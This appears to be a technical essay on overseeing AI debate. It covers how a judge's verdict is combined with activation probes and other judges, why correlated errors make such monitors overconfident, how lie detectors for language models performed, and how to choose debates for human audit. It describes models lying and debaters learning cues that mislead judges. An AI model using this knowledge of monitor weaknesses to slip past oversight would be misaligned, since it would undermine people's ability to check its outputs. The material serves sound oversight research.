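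### Strong readings and third signals

A probe can change decisions if its readings vary in strength. Suppose the verdict favours A with probability 0.80 and a calibrated probe favours B with probability 0.95. The verdict gives odds of 4 to 1 for A, and the probe gives odds of 19 to 1 for B. Dividing 19 by 4 gives combined odds of 4.75 to 1 for B, or a probability of 0.826.

Combining a probe with the verdict can improve accuracy a lot, even if the probe is less accurate than the verdict on average. If a calibrated probe reads 0.95 in half of all debates and 0.55 in the other half, it is right 75% of the time. An overseer who follows the probe's strong readings, and otherwise follows a verdict that is right 80% of the time, will be right in $0.5\times0.95+0.5\times0.80=87.5\%$ of debates. In practice, the probe may be most confident about easy debates, which the judge usually gets right anyway,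 so the gain may be smaller.

This works only if readings of 0.95 are right 95% of the time. A probe trained on better-or-worse labels may give readings that are too extreme, as Girrbach and colleagues suspected, and would then have too much influence. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) uses a more cautious rule, which multiplies each probability by a weight based on the source's overall accuracy. For the 75% probe, a reading of 0.95 for B would contribute $(0.95-0.05)\times1.10=0.99$. A verdict for A from a judge with 80% accuracy would contribute 1.39, so A would win. The rule limits the damage from an overconfident probe but discards some of the information in a calibrated one.

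A third signal can help even if it only names a side. With independent accuracies of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, the weights are 1.39, 1.10 and 0.85. The two weaker signals together outweigh the verdict, so the rule is the same as a majority vote. The probability that at least two of them are right is

$$0.42+0.18+0.14+0.105=0.845$$

where 0.42 is the chance that all three are right and the other terms are the chances that exactly one is wrong. The third signal has to be right more than 57.1% of the time to matter, because otherwise it and the probe together can't outweigh the verdict. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) shows that when all the sources are equally accurate, an ordinary majority vote is the best rule.

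The likelihood score is a possible third signal in the valve debate. The third model's raw log-likelihoods favour B by 1.5 in total, and adding this to the earlier sum lowers the probability of A from 0.37 to 0.12. After the correction for common wording, the same model favours A by 1.0, and the probability of A rises to 0.61 instead. Which valve the overseers record would therefore depend on a correction they haven't tested. Neither 1.5 nor 1.0 is a calibrated log-odds, so before adding either to the sum, the overseers should check on past debates how often a gap of that size pointed to the correct answer.

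### When signals make the same mistakes

The probe uses the judge's own activations, so a speech that misleads the judge may also cause the probe to err. The table below keeps their accuracies at 80% for the judge and 75% for the probe but assumes that they are wrong together in 15 of 100 debates instead of 5.

| In 100 debates | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 70 |
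| Only the verdict right | 20 | 10 |
| Only the probe right | 15 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 15 |
| Accuracy when they agree | 92.3% | 82.4% |
| Verdict's accuracy when they disagree | 57.1% | 66.7% |

When the two signals agree, the log-odds rule still gives a 92.3% probability that they are right, which is about 10 points too high. When they disagree, it underestimates the probability that the verdict is correct, because shared errors make disagreements rarer and the more accurate signal is right in a larger share of those that remain.

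The correlation between the errors in this example is 0.58, and researchers have measured similar values between model judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers from RewardBench. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

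To describe how much information a panel provides, researchers convert the average correlation $\bar\rho$ among $n$ judges into an effective number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten open-weight judges, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected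 to all be wrong on fewer than one.

Item difficulty explained only about 7% of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy. Using judges from different companies helped little, since the judges in each of the three most correlated pairs came from different model families. When Kohli asked the judges to reason before answering, their errors became more correlated.

Other experiments also found that adding more judges was often no better than using the best one:

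- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.
- In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels beat the best individual judge by 0.06 percentage points.
- *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a different type of judge model. In 82 of 83 confident errors, its wrong answer matched the median answer of three language models.
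- *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) combined judges that rate debate speeches. The combination gained about 5 points with weak judges and nothing with strong ones.

Less similar judges have less correlated errors. In the RewardBench tests, the errors of a frontier judge and a small open-weight one had a correlation of 0.07, and a mixed panel of 11 judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.9 for its six frontier members. But the mixed panel's majority vote scored 91.5%, below the 93.3% of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. An overseer looking for a second signal needs one that makes different mistakes from the judge and is accurate enough to correct the judge's mistakes.

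These experiments compared judges with other judges, so the overseers in the valve case would have to measure how often the judge and its probe are wrong together. They might expect a probe on a debater to be more independent of the judge, because the debater has read the whole log. But both debaters' speeches influence the judge and could pass a debater's misreading on to it.

A simple correction is to divide the total log-odds by $1+(n-1)\bar\rho$. In the table's example, this lowers the confidence in agreements from 92.3% to 82.9%, close to the true 82.4%. But it also lowers the verdict's probability in disagreements from 57.1% to 54.5%, further from the true 66.7%. No single discount can correct both errors, so the overseer needs to learn a separate weight for each signal.

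### Learning the weights from labelled debates

*Stacking* means training a small classifier on the outputs of other classifiers. For debate, its inputs could be the log-odds of the verdict, the probe and any other signal:

$$P(A)=\sigma\left(b+c_vL_v+c_pL_p+\dots\right)$$

Here $L_v$ and $L_p$ are the log-odds from the verdict and the probe, and training finds the offset $b$ and the coefficients $c_v$ and $c_p$. The simple sum is the special case where $b$ is zero and both coefficients are one.

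In the shared-errors example, each signal only indicates a side, and a stacked classifier would learn weights of about 1.12 for the verdict and 0.42 for the probe, compared with 1.39 and 1.10 under the log-odds rule. The learned weights give the right confidence both when the signals agree ($1.12+0.42=1.54$, or 82%) and when they disagree ($1.12-0.42=0.70$, or 67%). The probe's weight falls by more than half because much of what it detects is already reflected in the verdict. The combined score still always favors the verdict's side, so stacking corrects the overseer's confidence here but doesn't make any decision more accurate.

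A probe does unusually well on the debates it was trained on, so a stacked classifier trained on readings from those debates would give the probe too much weight. The usual solution is to rotate the training and test sets, as Mukherjee and Sitaram did when testing their probes, and to train the classifier only on readings from debates that the probe wasn't trained on.

The main drawback of combining the signals is the number of labelled debates it needs, because disagreements matter most and there are few of them. In the shared-errors example, 100 labelled debates would contain about 15 disagreements. If the verdict was right in 10 of them, the 95% margin of error on its accuracy would be about 24 points either way, so the overseers couldn't tell whether to follow the verdict or the probe. With 1,000 labelled debates, the margin would fall to about 8 points. Mukherjee and Sitaram used between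 256 and 3,349 labels to compare probes with other methods, and they only had to train one reader at a time. For the pumping station, an engineer would have to investigate 1,000 failures to produce 1,000 labels.

Labels may also help less than the overseer hopes. Kohli used labelled items to weight each judge by its accuracy, but on the sentence task this raised the panel's accuracy only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Independent judges would have reached about 94%. A method that also used the correlations between judges recovered about a fifth of the shortfall on RewardBench but did worse than a majority vote on another dataset. Estimating each judge's accuracy without labels, from agreement alone, lowered accuracy to 70.7% on the sentence task, probably because judges that make the same mistakes agree with one another and so look accurate.

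These results are discouraging for panels of similar judges. Training a classifier on a verdict and a different kind of signal could work better, but the classifier will use anything that predicts the labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram's combined reader on LLMBar gained most of its accuracy from answer length. A classifier that learned to prefer short arguments on LLMBar could do badly on debates where the correct side needs more words.

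An overseer with few labels could use them to choose between simple rules instead of fitting weights. Hossain and colleagues trained a selector that used 100 labelled examples from each new dataset to choose between majority voting and three stricter rules for deciding which examples to keep. It chose majority voting on all eight factuality datasets they tried. They present the selector mainly as protection against using an unsuitable rule, since which rule works depends on whether most judges share a mistake or only a small group does.

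### SELENE's average over paraphrases

An overseer can also combine several verdicts from the same judge. *SELENE* (Verma, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Amazon in which several models answer a question and debate it if an initial check finds enough disagreement or misplaced confidence. A judge then scores the correctness of each final answer from 0 to 1 three times, using a slightly different version of the evidence each time. The system produces these versions by paraphrasing the evidence or leaving some of it out.

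The aim is to give more weight to stable scores. The paper calculates the total for answer $i$ as

$$S_i=\frac{\sum_k s_i^{(k)}\,e^{-\mathrm{Var}_k[s_i]}}{\sum_k e^{-\mathrm{Var}_k[s_i]}}$$

where $s_i^{(k)}$ is the score with version $k$ of the evidence and $\mathrm{Var}_k[s_i]$ is the variance of that answer's scores across the versions. But each answer has only one variance, so all of its scores get the same weight. The weight cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction, leaving an ordinary average.

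In the paper's example, two models disagree about whether Galileo invented the telescope. The judge scores the wrong answer, "yes", at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6, and the correct answer at 0.88, 0.91 and 0.90. The formula gives 0.63 and 0.90, which are the plain averages. The correct answer has both the higher average and the lower variance, so the example can't show that stability made a difference.

A rule could penalise instability by multiplying the average by $e^{-\mathrm{Var}}$. Scores of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4 average 0.80 with a variance of 0.08, so the penalty would lower the score to 0.74. An answer that scored 0.75 every time would then win, although it would lose under the published formula. Amazon's software may contain a rule of this kind, but the published formula and algorithm both describe an average.

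Verma and colleagues compared SELENE with CFMAD, an earlier debate system that uses a single judgment. All methods in the main comparison used GPT-4 Turbo.

| Method | BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | CosmosQA (everyday reasoning) | Amazon's internal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no debate | 71.8% | 61.3% | baseline |
| CFMAD | 83.8% | 74.3% | +10.6 points |
| SELENE | 84.9% | 75.5% | +14.7 points |

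The gains over CFMAD on the public datasets are just over one point, and the paper gives no margins of error. With GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, SELENE's overall gains on these datasets were between 1.3 and 2.2 points. On questions that needed more than two rounds of debate, repeated judging scored 86.1% on BoolQ and 80.2% on CosmosQA, about 5 and 6 points above CFMAD. This is better evidence that several judgments help with hard cases. But the paper doesn't compare the method with a plain average of three judgments, so the result doesn't support weighting by stability.

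The paper also reports that judgments became more stable. It defines stability as one minus the variance of the three scores, averaged over all questions. Stability rose from 0.84 to 0.93 on BoolQ, from 0.79 to 0.89 on CosmosQA and from 0.72 to 0.88 on the internal questions. The 0.72 is hard to reconcile with this definition. Three scores between 0 and 1 have the highest variance, 0.22, when two are at one end and one is at the other, so stability should never fall below 0.78. Statisticians sometimes divide by two instead of three when calculating variance, which lowers the limit to 0.67. Even then, the judge's scores would have to be almost as scattered as possible on most questions.

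Averaging over paraphrases should reduce errors that depend on wording, but not errors that the judge repeats with every version.

Developers can already combine several judges' scores with *VERDICT* (Kalra and Tang, 2025), a Haize Labs library that can take their average or maximum. In the company's own tests on expert questions, taking the maximum of three GPT-4o judgments, each followed by a self-check, scored 79.2%, compared with 64.7% for a single GPT-4o judge. The test doesn't separate the effect of the self-checks from that of the maximum. Taking the maximum is also lenient, because one mistaken approval can be enough to accept an answer. On a safety test of 450 prompts, averaging two judgments scored 96.4% and GPT-4o alone scored 96.0%, a difference of two prompts.

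### A judge, a self-evaluation and a restricted probe

The best recent test of combining a judge with internal signals comes from lie detection, not debate. In July 2026, 19 teams competed to detect lies by language models in Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026). The organisers first asked a model the same question several times without pressure to lie. If it answered consistently and later contradicted that answer, they labelled the later response a lie. In one track, detectors could use only conversations with the model and a smaller trusted judge. In the other, they could also use the model's activations and probabilities.

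EleutherAI, a research group that entered both tracks, built its detector around the trusted judge, Qwen 3.5 9B:

1. The judge answers the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply.
2. It rewrites the reply as a numbered list of factual claims, leaving out emphasis and filler.
3. It decides whether the reply is honest or deceptive, using its own knowledge. It does this twice, with the order of the options swapped.

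For the track with internal access, the team added two signals. The first was a self-evaluation, in which the team had the suspect model audit its own conversation as if it were someone else's and asked whether the final reply was accurate and honest. The detector computed a score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and gave it the same weight as the judge's score. The second was a linear probe, which the detector used only if the conversation involved software tools and the judge had found no factual claims to check.

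The table shows the AUROC for the three suspect models on the two validation datasets, Iris and Notus.

| Dataset and suspect model | Judge alone | Judge with self-evaluation and restricted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Iris, Nemotron | 0.976 | 0.987 |
| Iris, Qwen | 0.967 | 0.992 |
| Iris, Gemma | 0.956 | 0.983 |
| Notus, Nemotron | 0.923 | 0.905 |
| Notus, Qwen | 0.872 | 0.932 |
| Notus, Gemma | 0.859 | 0.871 |
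| **Mean** | **0.926** | **0.945** |

The combined detector did better in five of the six cases, and about half of the total gain came from Qwen on Notus. Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest replies, improved more, from 83.2% to 89.0%. EleutherAI gives no separate results for the two added signals, so these figures don't show how much the probe contributed.

The team's detectors may score somewhat lower on new data, because the team tried around 290 designs and used the validation leaderboard to guide its work. The organisers had not yet announced results on the hidden test data when the team published its account. On the final day, another team, SAIN, overtook it on both tracks with AUROCs of about 0.95 and 0.97. SAIN fine-tuned a model to detect lies in a single pass, which fits the earlier evidence that labels can be more useful for training a judge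 than for correcting one.

EleutherAI restricted its probe because probes had repeatedly failed on new data. The team trained more than ten variants, and those that looked good during development often fell to chance or below on the leaderboard. After the competition, it tested five of the probes on a broad collection of 28 deception datasets. Each worked very well on some datasets, but each also gave honest replies significantly higher deception scores than lies on at least one new dataset. With so many datasets, a few such reversals could be due to chance, but chance alone would rarely produce one for every probe. One of the organisers' baseline probes was similarly uneven on Iris, with an AUROC of 0.854 for Qwen and 0.338 for Gemma.

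A reversed probe does much more damage to a combined score than a useless one. In the earlier example, the probe read 0.95 in half the debates, and following those readings raised accuracy from 80% to 87.5%. If the same readings were right only 5% of the time on a new kind of debate, accuracy would fall to 42.5%. The overseer wouldn't notice from the scores, which would look as confident as before. EleutherAI's restriction limits this risk by using the probe only where the judge has nothing to check and a weak signal is most likely to help. The team also suggests training several narrower probes and letting a judge learn when each one is informative.

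The judge's success may not carry over to debate, because most of the lies contradicted facts that the judge could know. EleutherAI showed this with 120 trivia questions to which the suspect always replied that it didn't know the answer, though in half the cases it did. The replies were identical, so they couldn't reveal the lies, but three judge models still detected them with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer the question itself predicted the lies even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. When either Qwen or the suspect didn't know an answer, the other usually didn't either. A judge that shares so much of the suspect's knowledge probably also shares its gaps, in which case adding the suspect's self-evaluation to the judge's score would count the same gaps twice.

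The valve judge can't rely on its own knowledge, because only the log records which valve failed first, so its overseers have more reason to want a second signal. But they trained their probe on a limited set of past debates. They could copy EleutherAI's restriction and add the probe's log-odds only when a debate resembles the training debates, for instance when it concerns an equipment failure and both sides quote from a log. They would still need labelled debates of that kind to check that the probe's log-odds favour the correct argument.

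## Treating disagreement as a reason to audit

An overseer with too few labelled debates to trust a probe's choice can still use the probe to decide which debates someone should check. In the valve debate, the conflict would be a reason to have an engineer read the log, but it wouldn't settle which valve failed first. A probe can be useful for this even if it is less accurate than the judge, as long as it disagrees with the judge more often when the judge is wrong than when the judge is right.

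In the earlier example, the judge is right in 80% of debates and the probe in 75%. If their errors are independent, they disagree in 35 of 100 debates. A perfect audit of those 35 corrects the 15 in which only the probe was right, which raises accuracy from 80% to 95%. The log-odds rule couldn't improve accuracy in this example because it always gave the same answer as the judge.

The gain is smaller if the judge and the probe share more of their mistakes. If both are wrong in 15 debates instead of 5, they disagree in only 15 debates, and the audits correct only 5 verdicts.

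| In 100 debates | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements to audit | 35 | 15 |
| Verdicts corrected | 15 | 5 |
| Accuracy after auditing every disagreement | 95% | 85% |
| Accuracy after auditing the same number at random | 87% | 83% |
| Wrong verdicts left among the agreements | 5 | 15 |

Auditing disagreements beats auditing at random by 8 points in one column but only 2 in the other. The best accuracy these audits can reach is 100% minus the share of debates in which both signals are wrong.

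### Why some agreements need an audit too

When the judge and the probe agree, they are both wrong 7.7% of the time if their errors are independent and 17.6% of the time if they share errors. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about two language models that flagged website content for review. Their disagreements could form a queue for human reviewers, but agreement "cannot close a case", because both models may have the same knowledge gaps.

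An overseer who audits only disagreements and counts every agreement as correct will also overestimate the judge. With independent errors, the judge appears to be right in 85 of 100 debates, because the two signals agree in 65 and the audits confirm the judge's verdict in 20 more. With shared errors, the judge appears to be right in 95. Its true accuracy is 80% in both cases, so the overestimate grows as the two signals share more mistakes.

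Medical researchers encounter this problem in *discrepancy analysis*, where they compare a new diagnostic test with an imperfect older one and use a further test only on patients for whom the two disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of such methods, reports that experts typically advise against discrepancy analysis because its estimates are biased. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* also gives it as an example of how bias enters a study. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* found that in cancer screening trials that use two tests in sequence, the size of the bias depends partly on how likely both tests are to miss the same case.

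The remedy is to audit a random sample of the agreements and scale up the results to account for the sampling rate. Suppose the overseers have 1,000 debates, and the judge and the internal signals make the same error in some of them. The overseers audit all 150 disagreements and find 50 wrong verdicts, then audit a random tenth of the 850 agreements and find 15 wrong verdicts among those 85. Each of the 15 represents ten debates, so the estimated total is $50+15\times10=200$ wrong verdicts, which matches the judge's true accuracy of 80%. The margin of error on the accuracy estimate is about 7 percentage points either way.

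Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes that judges share. Their estimate of the correlation between judges' errors rose only from 0.208 to 0.226 when they randomly flipped up to 10% of the reference labels. An auditor's occasional random mistakes therefore shouldn't spoil the estimate, but an auditor who tends to make the same mistakes as the judge could.

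Random audits can also reveal what kind of mistake the signals share. When all nine of Kohli's judges were wrong about how two sentences were related, 51% of their wrong answers were "contradiction", although that was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items. An overseer who found such a pattern could change the judge's instructions or audit every debate that ended in that answer.

The sampling has to continue when the debaters change. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a judge's error rate can depend on the work it evaluates, so a rate measured on one agent may not apply to another. The paper recommends auditing a random sample with known selection probabilities and tracking the result with a *confidence sequence*, a margin of error that remains valid however often someone checks it. In debate, each round of training changes the debater somewhat, so last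 month's rate of shared errors may be out of date.

### SELENE's gate

SELENE, the Amazon system described earlier, uses disagreement to decide which questions need a debate. Several agents answer a yes-or-no question independently. Agent $i$ gives an answer $r_i$, a stated confidence $c_i$ and its reasoning, and the system records the log-likelihood $\ell_i$ of the answer. Verma and colleagues then compute two numbers.

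The first is the disagreement between agents. A model converts each agent's question, reasoning and answer into a vector $E_i$, and the system averages the distance between vectors over all pairs of the $N$ agents:

$$D=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl[1-\cos(E_i,E_j)\bigr]$$

If every agent reasons in much the same way, $D$ is close to zero. The other number is the average gap between stated confidence and likelihood:

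$$M=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|c_i-\sigma(\ell_i)\bigr|$$

The agents skip the debate only if both numbers fall below thresholds, which Verma and colleagues tuned on a small validation set but don't report. If the agents skip it, a single judge checks their shared answer. In one example, all the agents agree that Everest is the highest mountain, with $D=0.03$ and $M=0.05$, and they skip the debate. When two of three agents confidently claim that penguins can fly, $D=0.48$ and $M=0.42$, and the system starts a debate.

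The published formula for $M$ can't produce the Everest figure if the agents are confident. A log-likelihood is never above zero, so $\sigma(\ell_i)$ is never above 0.5. For an answer with probability $p$, it equals $p/(1+p)$. An agent that gives its answer a probability of 0.99 and states a confidence of 0.99 has a gap of 0.49, larger than the gap in the penguin example. Comparing $c_i$ with $p$ would reduce the gap to zero, and Amazon's software may do something like this.

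Even with that correction, the gate could let uncertain answers through. If every agent gives the same answer, assigns it a probability of 0.5 and reports a confidence of 0.5, $M$ is zero and $D$ may be small as well. The system would then skip the debate even though all the agents are guessing. An overseer who uses the gate to choose audits should add a separate rule for low confidence.

The table gives the results. Cost is the number of tokens used, as a multiple of the cost of asking one model once.

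| Dataset | Questions that skipped debate | Accuracy on skipped questions | CFMAD, which always debates | Cost with the gate | Cost of CFMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 58% | 82.1% | 83.6% | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| CosmosQA | 43% | 73.2% | 74.8% | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Amazon's internal questions | 27% | 0.8 points lower | not published | 2.1 | 3.9 |

The gate saved roughly half the computation and lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points or less. That is a good trade for a question-answering service, but about 18% of the skipped BoolQ answers were wrong even though the agents had reasoned alike. If SELENE's overall accuracy of 84.9% on BoolQ comes from the same runs, accuracy was about 89% on the debated questions, higher than on the skipped ones. Either the debates corrected the answers to many hard questions, or the gate was poor at recognising easy ones. The published results don't include the agents'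 accuracy on the two groups before any debate, so we can't tell which.

The gate also has a different purpose from an audit. When it finds a conflict, it starts more debate among models, and no person checks the answer. More debate can help if the agents have overlooked something they know, but it can't supply a fact that none of them has.

### Detecting a distorted judgment

A warning can be useful without favouring either argument. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, used a judge's activations to predict when irrelevant features of an answer would lower its score. An overseer could audit the debates with the strongest warnings. This differs from using a probe's confidence to abstain, because the detector predicts the judge's errors rather than which answer is right.

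The researchers took answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and made versions that kept the same factual content. Some versions added a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful, or attributed the answer to an outdated model. Others changed the length or tone. Judges scored each version from 1 to 10.

Unfavourable cues lowered the average score from all seven judges, by 0.85 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.36 for GPT-4.1. The unfavourable note about reviewers lowered scores the most, by an average of 1.56 points with Llama. Favourable cues had much less effect, and a note that most reviewers had liked the answer lowered the score slightly.

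To build the detector, Xu and colleagues recorded Llama's activations at the last token of the prompt. At each layer, they found directions that separated ordinary inputs from those with a damaging cue. They measured how far a new input lay along these directions and used logistic regression to predict whether its score would drop by at least one point. They also trained a more flexible detector that used boosted decision trees and many more features of the activations. For comparison, they asked GPT-4o mini to read the answer and estimate whether a judge would mark it down.

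| Detector | AUROC on familiar benchmarks | AUROC on new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Directions in the activations | 0.869 | 0.821 |
| Boosted trees with more activation features | 0.902 | 0.751 |
| GPT-4o mini reading the text | 0.638 | 0.624 |

The simpler detector lost 5 points on new benchmarks and the boosted trees lost 15, so an overseer should prefer the simpler one when debate topics change. Its AUROC also depended little on which benchmarks the researchers held out, ranging from 0.798 to 0.832 across six choices.

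The comparison with text favours the activation detectors, because they learned from examples of lowered scores while GPT-4o mini had no training for the task. Several of the cues were short inserted notes, which a trained text classifier might easily recognise. The results support using activations over simply asking another model, but they don't rule out that a trained text detector would do as well.

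There is better evidence that the directions affect the judge's scores. When the researchers pushed activations along them, ordinary answers received lower scores. Pushing the other way on altered answers removed a little over half of the distortion for the three cues they tested. Random pushes of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. Maiya and colleagues had found that removing a preference probe's direction made almost no difference, so there is more reason to think that this detector measures something that influences the judge.

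In the valve debate, the detector might respond if debater A claimed that most engineers who had seen debater B's theory rejected it. It would be less likely to help if A won by misdescribing a log entry, because that is an error about evidence. The new benchmarks contained new questions but the same seven kinds of cue. Debaters trained to win could discover other kinds, and the detector's AUROC on those could be lower than 0.821.

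### Debates that end without an answer

Some debate designs let the judge decline to pick a winner, so a doubtful case can reach an auditor without a probe to flag it. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an early proposal from Anthropic and New York University to leave a debate undecided if neither side made a complete and convincing case. The researchers meant this as a partial remedy for obfuscated arguments.

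The experiments in the update didn't test an undecided option. The judge read two arguments about a hidden passage and had to choose between two answers. Training it alongside the debater raised its accuracy from 73.1% to 77.7% on 500 new questions, but the results don't show how many of its mistakes the option would have prevented.

Prover-estimator debate gives a more exact condition for withholding an answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates obfuscation with a large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors could take an impractical amount of computing. A dishonest debater can therefore divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that each range contains no factor, and its opponent can't tell which of these claims is false.

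In the new format, a *prover* breaks its argument into smaller claims and an *estimator* assigns each a probability. The prover says whether an estimate is too high or too low and picks one claim to debate further. It gains only if it is right about the direction of the error. If one of 100 claims is false and nobody can find it, the estimator can give each claim a 99% chance of being true. The prover can't expect to gain by challenging any of these estimates, and the estimator doesn't have to find the flaw.

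An honest prover needs an argument whose conclusion remains reliable despite small doubts about its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *ρ-stable* if its conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\varepsilon$ of being wrong whenever each part has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. In their example, two thirds of studies support a drug. At least a quarter of those supporting studies would have to be flawed for the majority to disappear, so $\rho=4$.

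Debater A's hypothetical 100-step pressure calculation is much less stable. If exactly one step is wrong and all are equally likely to be wrong, each step has only a 1% chance of error. The conclusion is nevertheless certain to fail, so $\rho$ is at least 100. The honest prover's guaranteed payoff is $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the depth of the argument. For $d=2$, it is 1/64 when $\rho=4$ and one in a million when $\rho=100$. In practice, the format can't reward a long chain of fragile steps, even if the chain is correct.

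Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) say in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that the protocol returns no answer when stability fails. They consider the protocol safe for every question but useful only for stable ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the same outcome as rejecting the prover's argument. An overseer shouldn't treat this outcome as a win for the other side, because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. If A's calculation failed because it was unstable, the log would still need checking.

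The guarantee is a mathematical result that assumes the prover can answer all the smaller claims, and nobody has yet shown how often real questions meet the stability condition. An earlier version of the proof defined stability in a way that led to an error in the main theorem, which the researchers have since corrected. If most questions are unstable, overseers will have many unanswered debates and will still need a way to choose which to audit.

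Buhl and colleagues suggest another way to withhold an answer when an AI system writes research papers. A version of the model trained as a checker would debate each paper several times, and developers would use the paper only if every debate ended with a verdict that it was sound. As with panels of judges, repeated approvals would add little assurance if the same mistake affected every debate.

### What an auditor can check

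The engineer auditing the valve debate could first check debater A's claim about a routine adjustment, then read the pages that neither debater quoted. The engineer should also ask whether the question has a clear answer. If "failed" could mean either a loss of pressure or a complete blockage, both debaters could be right under different definitions.

Checking the question is worth the time even when experts wrote it. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), AI auditors looked for shortcuts in models' solutions to difficult science problems, and experts reviewed a sample. About 3% of the sampled problems were defective, with a wrong reference answer or impossible conditions. In two cases, an auditor mistook a model's attempts to solve an impossible problem for cheating.

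The study also found that AI auditors tended to judge whether a solution looked like a proper derivation, while experts checked whether the model had done the steps its conclusion depended on. The AI auditors sometimes mistook honest errors for fabrication and standard approximations for an attempt to change the problem. An auditor who rewards the appearance of rigour could repeat the judge's mistake about A's tidy timeline. The kind of disagreement can suggest where to look. For instance, confident reasoning that the judge rated as weak is a reason to check the evidence first.

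Auditors should reach their own answer before they see the verdict or the probe's reading. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) did this when checking model judges that looked for unrequested actions by AI agents. The human reviewer saw the conversation and the scoring rules but not the judge's decision, and could answer "can't tell". For each judge, the researchers sampled four cases with the behaviour, three without it and three borderline ones, then weighted the results to represent all the cases.

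Each audit also gives the overseers a labelled debate they could use to retrain the probe. But if all the labels come from disagreements, the new training set will contain none of the mistakes the judge and probe share. Auditing the randomly chosen agreements therefore helps with training as well as measurement.

### Choosing cases under a fixed budget

An overseer who can't audit every disagreement could rank the debates by how much each hour of auditing is expected to save:

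$$\text{priority}=\frac{P(\text{recorded answer is wrong})\times\text{cost of the error}}{\text{cost of the audit}}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that replacing the wrong valve wastes 40 hours of work and auditing a debate by reading a log takes 6. If the overseers would otherwise record B with 63% confidence, as the log-odds rule suggested, the chance of an error is 0.37, so a perfect audit prevents an average of 14.8 hours of wasted work and is clearly worthwhile. When the verdict and the probe agree, the average is 3.1 hours if their errors are independent, which is less than the audit takes, and 7.1 if they share errors at the rate in the table, which is more. Whether to audit agreements routinely therefore depends on how often the two share errors, which only random audits can measure.

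The ranking also depends on what the overseer would do without an audit. If a calibrated probe gives B a probability of 0.95 and the verdict gives A 0.80, an overseer who follows the verdict has an 83% chance of being wrong and should audit that debate early. An overseer who follows the combined score would choose B, with a 17% chance of error, and would do better to audit debates where the combined probability is close to 50%.

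Using some audits on randomly chosen agreements only slightly reduces the number of verdicts corrected. If the judge and the internal signals share some errors, and overseers have time to audit 100 of 1,000 debates, checking 100 disagreements would correct about 33 verdicts. Checking 80 disagreements and 20 random agreements would correct about 30. Twenty agreements are too few to estimate precisely how often agreed verdicts are wrong, but the overseers could pool results from several batches if the debaters stayed the same.

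Disagreements aren't always the best cases for measuring accuracy, though. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) simulated audits for comparing versions of coding agents. Assigning more of the labels to tasks where the judges disagreed still left an interval 15 points wide after 80 audits, and it didn't reliably beat a well-tuned estimate that combined judge scores with an unbiased sample. An overseer should favour disagreements when trying to correct mistakes, but may need a more even sample to estimate the judge's error rate.

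When verdicts serve as training labels, the overseer can also leave unaudited disagreements out of the training set. In the shared-errors example, this would raise label accuracy from 80% to 82.4% but discard 15% of the labels. The probe would have missed all the remaining errors, and the debaters would get no practice on the disputed questions.

### When the auditor is no better than the judge

The calculations so far assume a perfect auditor, but people use debate because they can't easily answer the question themselves. If an auditor is right in a share $q$ of the disagreements, accuracy after the audits is

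$$P(\text{both signals right})+d\,q$$

where $d$ is the share of debates in which the signals disagree. An auditor with $q=0.8$ would raise accuracy from 80% to 88% with independent errors and to 82% with shared errors. With $q=0.6$, accuracy would rise to 81% in one case and fall to 79% in the other. The auditor has to beat the verdict's accuracy on the disputed debates, which is 57.1% or 66.7% here, and those debates may be harder than average for the auditor too.

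Experts who settle disagreements can overrule an AI system that is right. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, an AI system read scans alongside a person, and human readers settled disagreements between them. They overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had correctly called back a woman with cancer. Only 13 of these cancers were detected at that screening, while 28 appeared before the next screening and 52 at the next one, so for most of the women the evidence that the AI had been right came later.

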